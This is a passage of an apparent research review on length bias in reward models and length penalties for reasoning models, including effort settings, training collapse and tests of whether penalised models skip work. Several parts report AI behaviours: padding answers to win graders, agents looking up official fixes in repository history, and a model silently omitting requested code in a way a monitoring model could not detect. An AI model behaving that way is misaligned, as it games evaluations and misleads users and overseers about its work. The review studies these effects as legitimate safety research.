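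After the correction, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the correction was incomplete despite the near-zero correlation. When people had preferred the shorter answer, the corrected reward model agreed with them 45% of the time, up from 39% but still worse than chance.

The language models trained this way kept their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so there is no sign that making length neutral reduced their abilities. Chen and colleagues also compared the method with a fixed deduction per token. The deduction improved quality at a given length, as judged by GPT-4, but by less than their method did. They argue that a fixed deduction cannot keep up because the relation between reward and length keeps shifting during training.

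Park and colleagues did use a constant. They started from an objective that subtracts α points per token from the reward, and derived the matching change to direct preference optimisation. Their method adds this term to the comparison between a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂:

α(|*y*₁| − |*y*₂|)

The bars stand for length in tokens. The model then learns more from pairs in which people chose the shorter answer and less from pairs in which they chose the longer one.

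In practice, this length penalty mostly cancelled the bonus for length, and the models still wrote slightly longer answers than before preference training. In one long run on dialogues, the corrected model ended with answers almost half as long as the uncorrected model's, and GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers, rated them higher. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly reports that separating the preference for length from the rest of the training signal made answers 10 to 40% shorter and improved performance.

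Earlier attempts by Singhal and colleagues had been less successful. With an explicit length penalty, training failed to raise the reward on two of their three datasets. On the third, answers fell from 94 tokens to 72, but the panel preferred them to the uncorrected model's answers only 44% of the time. Balancing the comparisons so that the shorter answer was preferred as often as the longer one worked well on the technical questions, where answers fell from 257 tokens to 148 and the panel preferred them 57% of the time. On the open-ended questions, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance.

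### Correcting the evaluation

Judges can have the same bias as reward models, which makes it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be concise or detailed. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

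To remove this effect, they fitted an equation that predicts the judge's choices:

chance of winning = logistic(model + φ tanh(Δ*n*/σ) + instruction)

The first term measures how good the model is, and the last measures how its performance varies with the difficulty of the instruction. In the middle term, Δ*n* is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the typical size of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function levels off, so doubling an already large difference changes little. Setting Δ*n* to zero estimates how often the model would win if both answers had the same length.

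The range for the baseline model shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's ranking of 38 models also correlated more closely with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. The voters may also respond to surface features, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the bias is gone.

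Dubois and colleagues found that the correction could be exploited too. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. These mostly useless answers had a win rate of 3.7% on the uncorrected benchmark but 25.9% under a simple version of the correction, which treated their losses as an effect of shortness and raised their score to compensate. Limiting φ reduced the win rate to 12.2%. A grader that compensates for shortness can therefore reward unfinished answers.

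### Where length bias stands now

The bias towards long answers persists. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learned a reward from expert answers, using eight measurable features that included length. When they trained a model against a fixed version of this reward, its answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. Updating the reward as the model changed kept answers near 648 tokens. The model trained with updates beat the original model in 86% of decided comparisons, against 58% for the one trained on the fixed reward. Leaving length out of the reward worked nearly as well, with a win rate of 84% even without updates.

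Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was almost three times as long. An unbiased reward model should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model ranked the correct answer higher far more often when it was padded. Padding had the opposite effect on several leading newer models, which could score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to training data that developers had selected to remove the old bias.

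An average correlation can hide such a penalty. One of the over-corrected models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers across a varied benchmark (a correlation of 0.27), possibly because the longer answers were better. The penalty appears only when the length changes and the content stays the same.

Correcting for length can also go wrong when answers to different questions are pooled. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) subtracts from each score the average score of answers of similar length, and reports an average gain of 3.11 points across 33 reward models on a standard benchmark. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on five reward models. Across all questions, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, the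 four newer models now scored shorter ones higher, and on mathematics problems all five scored longer ones higher. Reinforcement learning of the kind described earlier compares attempts at the same task, so the correlation within each question is the one that affects training.

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this variation by adapting the correction to each question. Like *ODIN*, its method scores length and quality separately, but it then combines the two scores to suit the question instead of discarding the length score. This makes sense if some users want a detailed answer.

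Lamparth and colleagues also trained a small Llama model with no length penalty, a medium penalty and a large penalty, with four runs at each level. The large penalty cut answers from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. The same training without a penalty did not change factual accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused both changes. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same under the large penalty.

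The reward model in this experiment was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Fein and colleagues had found to be over-corrected. The deduction therefore probably added to an existing penalty instead of cancelling a bonus.

This is close to the experiment that CAUSE requires, and the user's loss is large for a reduction of 34 tokens. But it is weaker evidence that the model is averse to effort. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the loss of hedging, since expressions of doubt add length and reward models tend to give them lower scores anyway. The wrong answers might come from writing less before settling on an answer, or from some other change in the model. Recalling a fact also takes little work, so a task with more steps would better test whether the model was avoiding work.

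Developers who set out only to remove a bonus for length may introduce a penalty without noticing. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that overshoots or shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer. The same reward can have different effects on different models, because training moves each model towards different answers. Developers therefore need to measure quality and other biases in the trained model's own output. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough of these measurements to establish that the correction had succeeded.

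### Long answers and hidden work

Length bias rewards the appearance of effort. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent that read 11 of 80 files but wrote a paragraph about each of the 80 could score higher than one that read them all and listed only the faults. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length as one of several surface features that can bias reward models, along with paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks. Removing the bonus for length reduces the incentive to write the padded report without penalizing the agent that read every file.

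The older models in these experiments had no separate place to reason, so the length of an answer also roughly measured the work that went into it. A penalty on the answer's length could remove useful steps along with the padding. A reasoning model can write 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 50-token answer. If the penalty counts only the answer, the model can shorten its answer without reasoning less. The penalty discourages reasoning only if it also counts the reasoning tokens.

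## Training experiments with reasoning models: overthinking and penalties on tokens

Experiments that penalise reasoning tokens come closer to the trade-off between success and effort in the formulas above than experiments on chatbot replies do. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem without favouring long answers, and the number of reasoning tokens is a better measure of a model's work than the length of a chatbot's reply. Most of the researchers who ran these experiments wanted to remove waste and were not looking for an aversion to effort.

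### Too much reasoning and too little

The standard example of overthinking is in the title of a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* To reduce overthinking, they trained models to prefer shorter solutions, such as the first correct one in a long chain of thought. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) found the same problem in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model that wrote more than a page before answering "How much is 1+1?"

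Extra reasoning can also lead a model from a right answer to a wrong one. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (Dai, Liu and Si, 2025) gives an example from a school math problem. Sam and Harry split 100 feet of fence, Harry gets 60 feet more than Sam, and the question is how much is "left over for Sam". Qwen3-8B worked out the correct answer, 20 feet, but kept reasoning about the words "left over" and answered 0 after 6,091 tokens. A copy trained with the paper's own length penalty answered 20 after 1,638 tokens. Another copy, trained with a simpler penalty, used about as many tokens (1,690) but still answered 0, so shorter reasoning alone was not enough to fix the error.

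A model can also underthink in a long chain of thought. Dai and colleagues describe chains full of shallow steps and frequent switches between approaches. A model that drops a good approach too early and then tries five bad ones uses too many tokens in total but too few on the approach that would have worked.

The best-known evidence of models doing less on hard tasks is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). It reported that reasoning models wrote more as puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi became harder, but that past a certain difficulty they wrote less, despite having plenty of tokens left, and their accuracy fell to zero. Critics replied that some of the puzzles were impossible to answer as set. A 15-disc Tower of Hanoi takes at least 32,767 moves, which would exceed a limit of 64,000 tokens at just two tokens per move, and some river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models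 could often write a short program that would produce the moves. Stopping early is sensible when the full answer will not fit, so the critics' reply explains part of the decline, but not the failures on smaller puzzles whose solutions would have fitted. Neither side varied a length penalty, so their results do not show whether one caused the decline.

### What a higher effort setting buys

Many models now offer an effort setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice matters by running eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at different settings on the same tasks. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, command-line work and repairs to real software.

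To measure waste, Sun and colleagues looked at tasks that a model had solved at every effort setting. On the software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high effort, and the agent called the model about twice as often. The largest increase for any model and test was 42-fold. The models did not switch to the cheaper approach when a task was easy, and the researchers conclude that the setting works more like a fixed multiplier than a cap. The comparison leaves out tasks solved only at higher effort, and higher effort often solved more tasks overall.

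The extra work included both checking and shortcuts, so more effort does not always mean more of the work the user wanted. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort settings, it averaged 6.6 verification steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. In other tasks, the software's stored history sometimes contained the official fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%.

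Agents also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high effort on the command-line tasks, it solved five tasks it had previously failed but failed eight it had previously solved, for a total of 73 out of 89. These losses are weak evidence that extra reasoning does harm, because each agent ran each task only once, and in a follow-up with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance. Sun and colleagues also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of agents in which higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

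Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, running it without reasoning cost more than four times as much as running it at low effort, and took an average of 21.5 calls instead of 5.4. Penalising only reasoning tokens could have the same effect, producing an agent that thinks less at each step but takes more steps.

When Sun and colleagues let models choose an effort setting from the task description, the choices were not consistently better than random ones. Better results came from a simple rule that started at the lowest setting and retried at the highest only if an outside check found a failure. This rule matched or beat the highest setting alone on every model and test, though part of its advantage comes from having a second attempt, and many real jobs have no outside check. The models' poor choices matter for the 80 files because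 a model that misjudges how much work a job needs will sometimes stop too soon even if it has no aversion to work.

### Penalising length among correct answers

Arora and Zanette's penalty is the starting point for much of the later work. Each attempt at a problem scores:

correct × (1 − α × sigmoid((*n* − *m*)/*s*))

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, *n* is the attempt's length, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct attempts at that problem. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 0.2, a correct attempt of average length scores 0.90, and one that is two standard deviations longer scores 0.82. No correct attempt can score below 0.80, so a long correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. Under a fixed penalty per token, by contrast, a long enough correct answer scores below zero.

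They trained two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for only 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. With α at 0.1, the larger model's reasoning on MATH, a standard set of problems, fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. On AIME, a competition for strong school students, an α of 0.2 cut reasoning from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and accuracy by two points. Two points is six of the 300 attempts, so the drop could easily be noise. The strongest penalty, with α at 0.4, reduced accuracy noticeably more.

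Training without any penalty also shortened these models' answers, so the fairest baseline is a model trained that way. Compared with this baseline, models trained with α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on grade-school problems and 22% fewer on AIME. Efficient stopping would produce this pattern, because answers to easy problems contain more unnecessary tokens.

The formula differs from an effort cost because it compares each attempt with the others. A worker who halves the work has less of a burden, but if a model halves the length of all its answers, *m* halves too, and an average correct answer still scores 0.90. Answers longer than the new average are still at a disadvantage, so the pressure to shorten continues until shorter attempts begin to fail.

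### Easing the penalty on hard problems

When the penalty per token is fixed, the damage depends on how often the model succeeds. Peng and colleagues show that wrong attempts, which score zero, pull down the average to which correct attempts are compared during training. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and each correct attempt uses 8,000 tokens and loses 0.0001 points per token. A correct attempt then scores 0.20 and the group averages 0.05, so before any rescaling the correct attempt is 0.15 above average, compared with 0.75 without the penalty. Training therefore reinforces correct answers least on problems where they are rare and require long reasoning.

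Their method scores correctness and length separately. It first compares right and wrong attempts as usual, and then subtracts this from each correct one:

β × (share of attempts that are correct) × (sigmoid(*z*) − average sigmoid(*z*) of the other correct attempts)

*z* is the relative length from Arora and Zanette's formula, and β sets the overall strength of the penalty. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, the penalty is a quarter of its full strength.

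*Just Enough Thinking* also penalizes each token more heavily on problems that the model usually solves. It reports halving the average token use of DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, without a significant loss of performance, and shifting some of the saved tokens to difficult problems. Dai and colleagues' simpler method, GRPO-λ, ranks the problems in each training batch by the share of correct attempts and applies Arora and Zanette's penalty only to the top fifth. For the other problems, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

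The table compares these methods with penalties that apply equally to all problems. GSM8K is a set of grade-school problems. The AIME results are from the 2025 exam for DeepScaleR-1.5B and the 2024 exam for Qwen3-8B.

| Model and training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, before | 86.9% | 1,700 | 31.1% | 8,301 |
| Fixed price per token | 77.2% | 224 | 27.5% | 6,437 |
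| Penalty scaled by success (Peng and colleagues) | 86.9% | 672 | 29.8% | 6,109 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 95.4% | 2,370 | 74.1% | 15,326 |
| Relative penalty on all problems | 95.4% | 1,323 | 71.9% | 9,266 |
| The same penalty, trained for longer | 94.6% | 250 | 32.1% | 2,037 |
| Penalty on top fifth only (Dai and colleagues) | 95.5% | 1,114 | 74.4% | 8,714 |

The equal penalties hurt the models most on different problems. Qwen3-8B, the larger model, lost the most on AIME but could still solve nearly all of the grade-school problems with 250 tokens. A small model can still need its reasoning on problems that are easy for people, and DeepScaleR-1.5B lost almost ten points on the grade-school set. The penalty saved it 1,476 tokens per problem there, or 1.5 cents at the earlier price of $10 per million, so a user who valued a correct answer at more than about 15 cents would have been better off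 without the penalty.

The scaled penalties largely avoided these losses. DeepScaleR-1.5B's AIME accuracy fell by 1.3 points, about six attempts in 480, while it used a quarter fewer tokens. But these methods treat a high success rate as a sign that a problem needs little work. In the earlier example, guessing "no fault" without reading was right for 95% of files, so a penalty scaled by success would apply at nearly full strength to the work needed to find the faults in the other 5%.

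### Gates, targets and budgets

A third approach limits the penalty to clear excess. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, add a length bonus to the ordinary reward, subject to three gates. Only correct attempts can receive it. Among those, only attempts that exceed the shortest correct one by more than a set tolerance, such as 200 tokens, receive less than the full bonus:

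bonus = 0.5 − (*n* − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

Correct attempts within the tolerance all receive 0.5, so they earn nothing extra for being shorter than average. The third gate turns the bonus off whenever accuracy in a batch of training problems falls too far below its best level so far. In one experiment, the limit was five points.

On logic puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 93% correctly using 535 tokens, compared with 79% and 2,632 tokens for the same training without the bonus. On the hardest puzzles, accuracy rose from 70% to 87%. In one of three mathematics experiments, average length over five tests fell from 3,072 tokens to 1,700, while average accuracy rose from 47.2% to 48.0%. The AIME score rose from 26.7% to 30.0%, which is one more question out of 30.

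Yuan and colleagues ran Arora and Zanette's penalty in the same experiment. It produced answers that were only a little shorter, at 1,537 tokens, but average accuracy fell to 35.5%. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Yuan and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well and tried only a few strengths of the other penalty. Still, models trained in different ways can give answers of almost the same length and differ greatly in accuracy.

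Some designs set a target length in advance. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* uses a reward that steps up or down at the target. A second version adjusts the target during training and penalises long reasoning more on easy questions. In one case it raised the AIME 2024 score by 5.3 points with 64% fewer tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lowers the token budget as training proceeds. The reasoning of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from about 3,700 tokens to between 1,600 and 2,000. However, the share of answers over budget eventually rose again because the budget was falling faster than the model could adapt.

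*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that steers a model's reasoning and can end it. If the reward only penalises going over budget, the controller can avoid the penalty by stopping before the problem is solved. The paper therefore deducts points from a wrong answer if the controller exceeds the budget or leaves much of it unused. The second deduction is meant to discourage shirking, but it also encourages busywork, because a controller that is going to fail anyway scores best if it uses almost exactly the whole budget.

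*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) gives the model *N* problems to work through in order with *B* tokens in total. The score is the number of correct answers divided by *N*, and unfinished problems earn nothing. There is no penalty per token, so extra reasoning lowers the score only if it leaves too few tokens for a later answer. With 80 files and enough tokens for all of them, careful reading would carry no penalty. If tokens were scarce, unnecessary reasoning about the third file could leave too few to reach a verdict on the eightieth. In the theory, the right λ was the value of tokens in their best other use, which here is solving the other problems in the batch. Such training might still teach a model to hurry through any long list, even when it has tokens to spare.

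### Why training collapses

The most serious failure in the table is in the row for longer training. Under a penalty on all problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy began to fall after about 40 training steps. By the time GRPO-λ had finished training, the model with this penalty had gone from 15,326 tokens of reasoning on AIME to 2,037, and its accuracy had dropped from 74.1% to 32.1%.

The scores do not support the idea that the model accepted failure to save effort. Dai and colleagues set α to 0.2, so a correct answer earned at least 0.8 points. The original model would therefore average at least 0.59 points on AIME, and the collapsed model at most 0.32. Since the collapsed model would earn less even under a reward that penalises length, its policy was not the best one under that reward, and the cause must lie in how training updated the model.

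Dai and colleagues think that the penalty shortened reasoning faster than the model could learn to reason well in fewer tokens. Arora and Zanette had found a more specific cause in a common piece of arithmetic. Many training methods divide each attempt's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose all attempts at a problem are correct and their scores are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The average is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest attempt ends up at:

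(α/2) ÷ (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

The α cancels out, so a tiny penalty has as much effect as a large one. The shortest of several correct answers also gets more reinforcement than a correct answer to a problem where half the attempts fail, which gets 1. When Arora and Zanette added this division to their own method, both length and accuracy fell sharply.

The Qwen3-8B training run that collapsed also used the division, so the same arithmetic probably contributed to the collapse. It cannot be the whole explanation, because GRPO-λ keeps the division and applies its penalty to exactly the problems with the most correct attempts, yet it stayed stable for 100 steps. Applying the penalty to only a fifth of problems may have left enough training on correctness to offset the pressure to shorten.

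Length penalties on wrong answers can cause an earlier collapse. The Chinese company behind Kimi k1.5 trained it with a length reward that gives the shortest attempt 0.5 points and the longest −0.5. Wrong attempts can receive the deduction but not the bonus. When Yuan and colleagues used this reward from the start of training on logic puzzles, answers quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable or fell. They argue that the model stopped exploring because long failed attempts scored worst, even when they contained the beginnings of a better method. Kimi's developers had applied the reward only after the main training and warned that using it earlier could do harm.

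In the extreme case, agents get no reward for success. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained agents with penalties for specific bad actions, such as deleting files or calling a customer before completing a required step. When these penalties were the only training signal, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing never breaks a rule. Li and Shi call this the "inaction trap".

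Adding a reward for success removed the trap. On command-line tasks, agents with both rewards broke rules 0.66 times per task, compared with 3.71 times for agents with only a reward for success. They also took about 13 productive actions per task instead of 4. Both groups solved roughly a tenth of the tasks, and the difference in success was within the noise. So a penalty does not by itself make an agent passive. Li and Shi advise developers to penalise identifiable bad actions and never a lack of progress. A length penalty does not follow this advice, because it penalises useful tokens as well as wasted ones.

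A secondary length penalty becomes the only training signal when every attempt at a task earns the same reward for success. This happens when every attempt fails, as in the earlier example of the shortest failure, and when every attempt succeeds. Applying the penalty only to correct attempts removes the problem on the hardest tasks, but on the easiest ones training can still reward only differences in length.

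### Longer answers without a length reward

Training can lengthen answers even when the reward doesn't depend on length. One reason, according to Dai and colleagues, is that a longer chain of thought has more chances to contain the right step. If long attempts succeed more often, training reinforces them along with any padding they contain.

A second reason is how some training methods average over tokens. GRPO, the widely used method on which GRPO-λ builds, compares several attempts at one problem. In the form that Peng and colleagues write out, it divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong attempts, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000, each have a distance of −1 from the average. Each token gets a push of −0.001 in the short attempt and −0.0001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages the long failure only a tenth as strongly per token, so failures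 tend to grow longer. Among correct attempts, the same division favours short ones, so the lengthening effect should be strongest where most attempts fail.

Whether answers get longer or shorter during training without a length penalty depends on the starting model. In Yuan and colleagues' logic experiment, the model trained without a length term averaged 1,477 tokens over all of training but 2,632 at the end. Arora and Zanette saw answers get shorter without a penalty, perhaps because their models had learned to imitate a larger model's long reasoning and had not been trained with reinforcement learning themselves. Plain GRPO hardly changed the length of Qwen3-8B's answers. The original model is therefore a poor substitute for the copy trained without a penalty that CAUSE requires.

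### What laboratories disclose

Developers of leading models use several of these methods, though they rarely publish exact penalties. According to Sun and colleagues, Kimi K3 received a penalty in training when an attempt exceeded the token budget for that problem. For agents, reasoning and tool-call text counted toward the budget. Kimi's documentation lists low, high and maximum effort settings, with maximum as the default, and the model always does some reasoning.

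*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models with different length penalties and limits on text length, then training a single model to reproduce their behaviour. The finished model has one mode without reasoning and two with it. In the highest mode, the model receives a hidden instruction that includes the words "absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and requires it to write out every intermediate step. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which covers a later model, reports that accuracy and length both rise steadily with the effort setting.

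Thinking Machines, an American company, gave its open model Inkling a stated effort level in each training task and adjusted the penalty per token to match, so the model could learn to write more when the penalty was lower. According to its documentation, users can choose any effort value from 0 to just under 1, with 0.9 as the default for high effort, but Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort* states that a higher value does not guarantee a longer or more accurate answer.

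Much less is public about the models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI trained its open models, gpt-oss, to follow effort keywords in their instructions. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found that two of these models used about the same number of tokens on simple arithmetic at low and high effort, and that the differences were small on other reasoning tasks too. They suggest that the setting acts as an upper limit, while training has already fixed how many tokens the model uses on each kind of problem. The fixed multiplier that Sun and colleagues observed seems to conflict with this, but they studied other models and included long agent tasks, where extra effort can go into more steps. According to Sun and colleagues, Anthropic's documentation says that its effort setting also changes how much a model plans and how many tools it calls.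 Their survey of training methods does not cover Anthropic's models.

Some effort settings work without a token penalty. When Alibaba's Qwen3 reaches its budget, the software interrupts its reasoning, so the model doesn't need to have learned to save tokens. Two products can therefore offer the same three settings but implement them differently. An agent that stops after 11 files might have reached a limit in one product and followed a learned habit in the other.

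Training with a stated effort level could also make an aversion to effort less likely. Inkling's training ties the token penalty to an instruction, so a user with an important job can ask for more work. A model that does little at a low setting is following instructions. An aversion would have to show up as missing work at the highest setting, where the instruction gives the model no reason to save tokens.

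### Why a benchmark score cannot reveal an aversion

Researchers usually judge a compressed model by its accuracy and token count on standard tests. The collapsed Qwen3-8B, which solved 32% of AIME problems, might have kept the ability to solve the others but begun to stop too early. It might instead have lost the ability to follow a long argument, or become worse at recognising that its work was unfinished. Any of these would produce the same score. As with the 80 files, offering more credit for a correct answer would help to show whether the ability remained, and so would preventing the model from ending its reasoning early.

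A stable AIME score is no more informative, because a model could keep its score and still skip work that nobody checks. Economists expect shirking when the principal cannot see the work, but a program can fully check the answer to an AIME problem. A model that skips a necessary step gets the answer wrong, and training has already penalised that. AIME does not test for cases such as an agent leaving a file unread and still handing in a convincing report.

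Token counts are an imperfect measure of reasoning because a model can express the same reasoning in fewer tokens. For example, a model that writes "check n=3, fails" instead of a full sentence uses fewer tokens but still does the check. During Inkling's training, its chain of thought became terser and dropped grammatical words while remaining understandable. Thinking Machines had not rewarded this style and attributes it to the pressure for efficiency.

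Standard tests also give the model no choice between a larger and a smaller job, so they cannot test for CHOICE. Their results can come close to meeting TRADE-OFF, as when DeepScaleR-1.5B lost ten points on grade-school mathematics problems. But that loss does not meet TRANSFER, because the training was also on mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) reports that shorter reasoning spread from mathematics to programming and general knowledge, but accuracy did not fall, so this result does not meet TRANSFER either.

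## Tests of penalised models: does the saving spread to other tasks?

Researchers can check for TRANSFER and CAUSE together by training copies of a model on one kind of task, with and without a length penalty, and then testing them on another. Arora and Zanette did this with the models they had trained on mathematics. In early 2026, two other researchers used the same penalty and examined how the trained models approached tasks, as well as how often they succeeded.

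### Losses outside mathematics

Arora and Zanette tested their models on logical deduction, where the task is to work out the order of some objects from clues, and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They ran the training three times at each penalty strength α, including zero. These are the average results on logical deduction:

| Training | 1.5B model: accuracy | Tokens | 7B model: accuracy | Tokens |
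|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 9,246 | 82.6% | 3,905 |
| α = 0 | 39.0% | 6,212 | 82.2% | 3,411 |
| α = 0.05 | 40.0% | 4,320 | 79.6% | 2,703 |
| α = 0.1 | 32.9% | 4,032 | 80.6% | 2,485 |
| α = 0.2 | 31.4% | 2,715 | 80.3% | 2,023 |
| α = 0.4 | 24.1% | 1,326 | 77.7% | 1,627 |

The penalty applied only to mathematics, yet answers to deduction puzzles became shorter and less accurate as it increased. The small model's figures are uncertain because its accuracy without a penalty varied by about nine points either side of the average. The larger model's accuracy varied by only one or two points at α = 0 and α = 0.4. Raising α from 0 to 0.4 lowered its accuracy by 4.5 points and saved about 1,800 tokens per answer, or 1.8 cents at the earlier price of $10 per million. A user who valued a correct answer at more than about 40 cents would have been better off without the penalty.

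On CommonsenseQA, the larger model wrote a third fewer tokens at α = 0.4 than at α = 0 and scored about one point lower, which could be noise. These questions need less reasoning, so shortening an answer is less likely to make it wrong.

The deduction results come closer than any earlier results to meeting TRADE-OFF, TRANSFER and CAUSE together. But a deduction puzzle, like a mathematics problem, has one right answer at the end of a chain of steps, so a habit of shorter working could carry over without any wider tendency to avoid work. The scores also don't show whether a model stopped too early or lost the ability to follow a long argument.

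### A cheaper way to check spelling

In the 2026 experiment, researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano, on 2,400 of Arora and Zanette's mathematics problems. The strongest training cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up in the runs they checked, but with only one attempt per problem, they could have missed a modest decline.

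In one test, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one, "independant". Before training, the model recited the text word by word and answered correctly 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with α at 0.4, it answered correctly 84% of the time. In half of the wrong attempts, it considered a whole paragraph at a time and reported no errors.

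The model settled on this shortcut at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had done more than make it stop sooner or use fewer words. When the researchers told it to go step by step, it returned to reciting each word, so it still had the ability. It did this after a single instruction, with no extra credit and no threat of a check, which fits a changed default better than a strong aversion.

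The training reward gives another reason for doubt. With α at 0.4, a wrong answer scores zero whatever its length. A correct answer scores 0.95 if it is two standard deviations shorter than average and 0.65 if it is two longer, so training favours the shorter method only if it is right at least 68% as often as the longer one. If checking by paragraph usually misses the error, it would have scored badly in training too. The model may have learned on mathematics problems that it could safely skim some steps, and then skimmed where it needed to check closely. The length penalty would still be the cause, but because it led the model to misjudge which work was necessary.

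The fall is only moderately certain. With 100 attempts per model, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 50. Every attempt used the same text and the same misspelling, so the result may not hold for other texts. The researchers compared the penalised model with the model before any reinforcement learning, and had no copy trained without the penalty (α = 0), so the mathematics training itself could have caused the change of method.

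### Leaving out code that needed no change

A second test, on computer code, included that control. Each task gave the model a class, a bundle of related functions called methods. The model had to turn one method into a separate function and return the complete revised code. The researchers ran 50 attempts per task with three models: the original Qwen3-4B, a copy trained for 100 steps without a penalty, and their most compressed copy, trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and another 60 at α = 0.6.

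The compressed copy succeeded far less often on two tasks. It wrote the new function correctly and then began copying out the class, but often stopped just before the place where the extracted method had been. None of the methods after that point needed changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method needed an edit, performance fully recovered.

The researchers call this a nuanced form of laziness, because the model made every change that mattered and skipped only copying the unchanged code. The instruction was to return all of the code, and anyone who pasted the reply over the old file would lose the missing methods. The shorter reply may be convenient for a programmer who just wants to see the changes.

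In the code test, the model could see all of the code and could tell that the remaining methods needed no edit. An agent that leaves 69 of 80 files unopened cannot know whether they contain faults. The code test is therefore evidence that a length penalty can suppress output the user asked for, but weak evidence that it suppresses investigation. The spelling test is closer to the case of the 80 files because the model had to look for an error, but its evidence is less certain.

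The researchers then asked another language model to read the reasoning from the code tasks and detect when the answer would leave out methods. It could not, because the reasoning did not mention the omission.

### Refusals and ordinary conversation

The researchers also gave the models 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception, and added a third model, the 7-billion-parameter one that Arora and Zanette had trained. Curt refusals were more common at α = 0.4 than at α = 0 in all three models, by roughly 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for Arora and Zanette's model and 3 for Nemotron Nano. Refusals with an explanation became less common, while the share of requests that the models complied with changed little and in no consistent direction. This is mostly a brief style spreading beyond mathematics, since the models refused about as often but explained their refusals less.

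Chance variation between answers is unlikely to explain these increases. However, the researchers' error estimates do not include variation between training runs, which was large for the small model on logical deduction.

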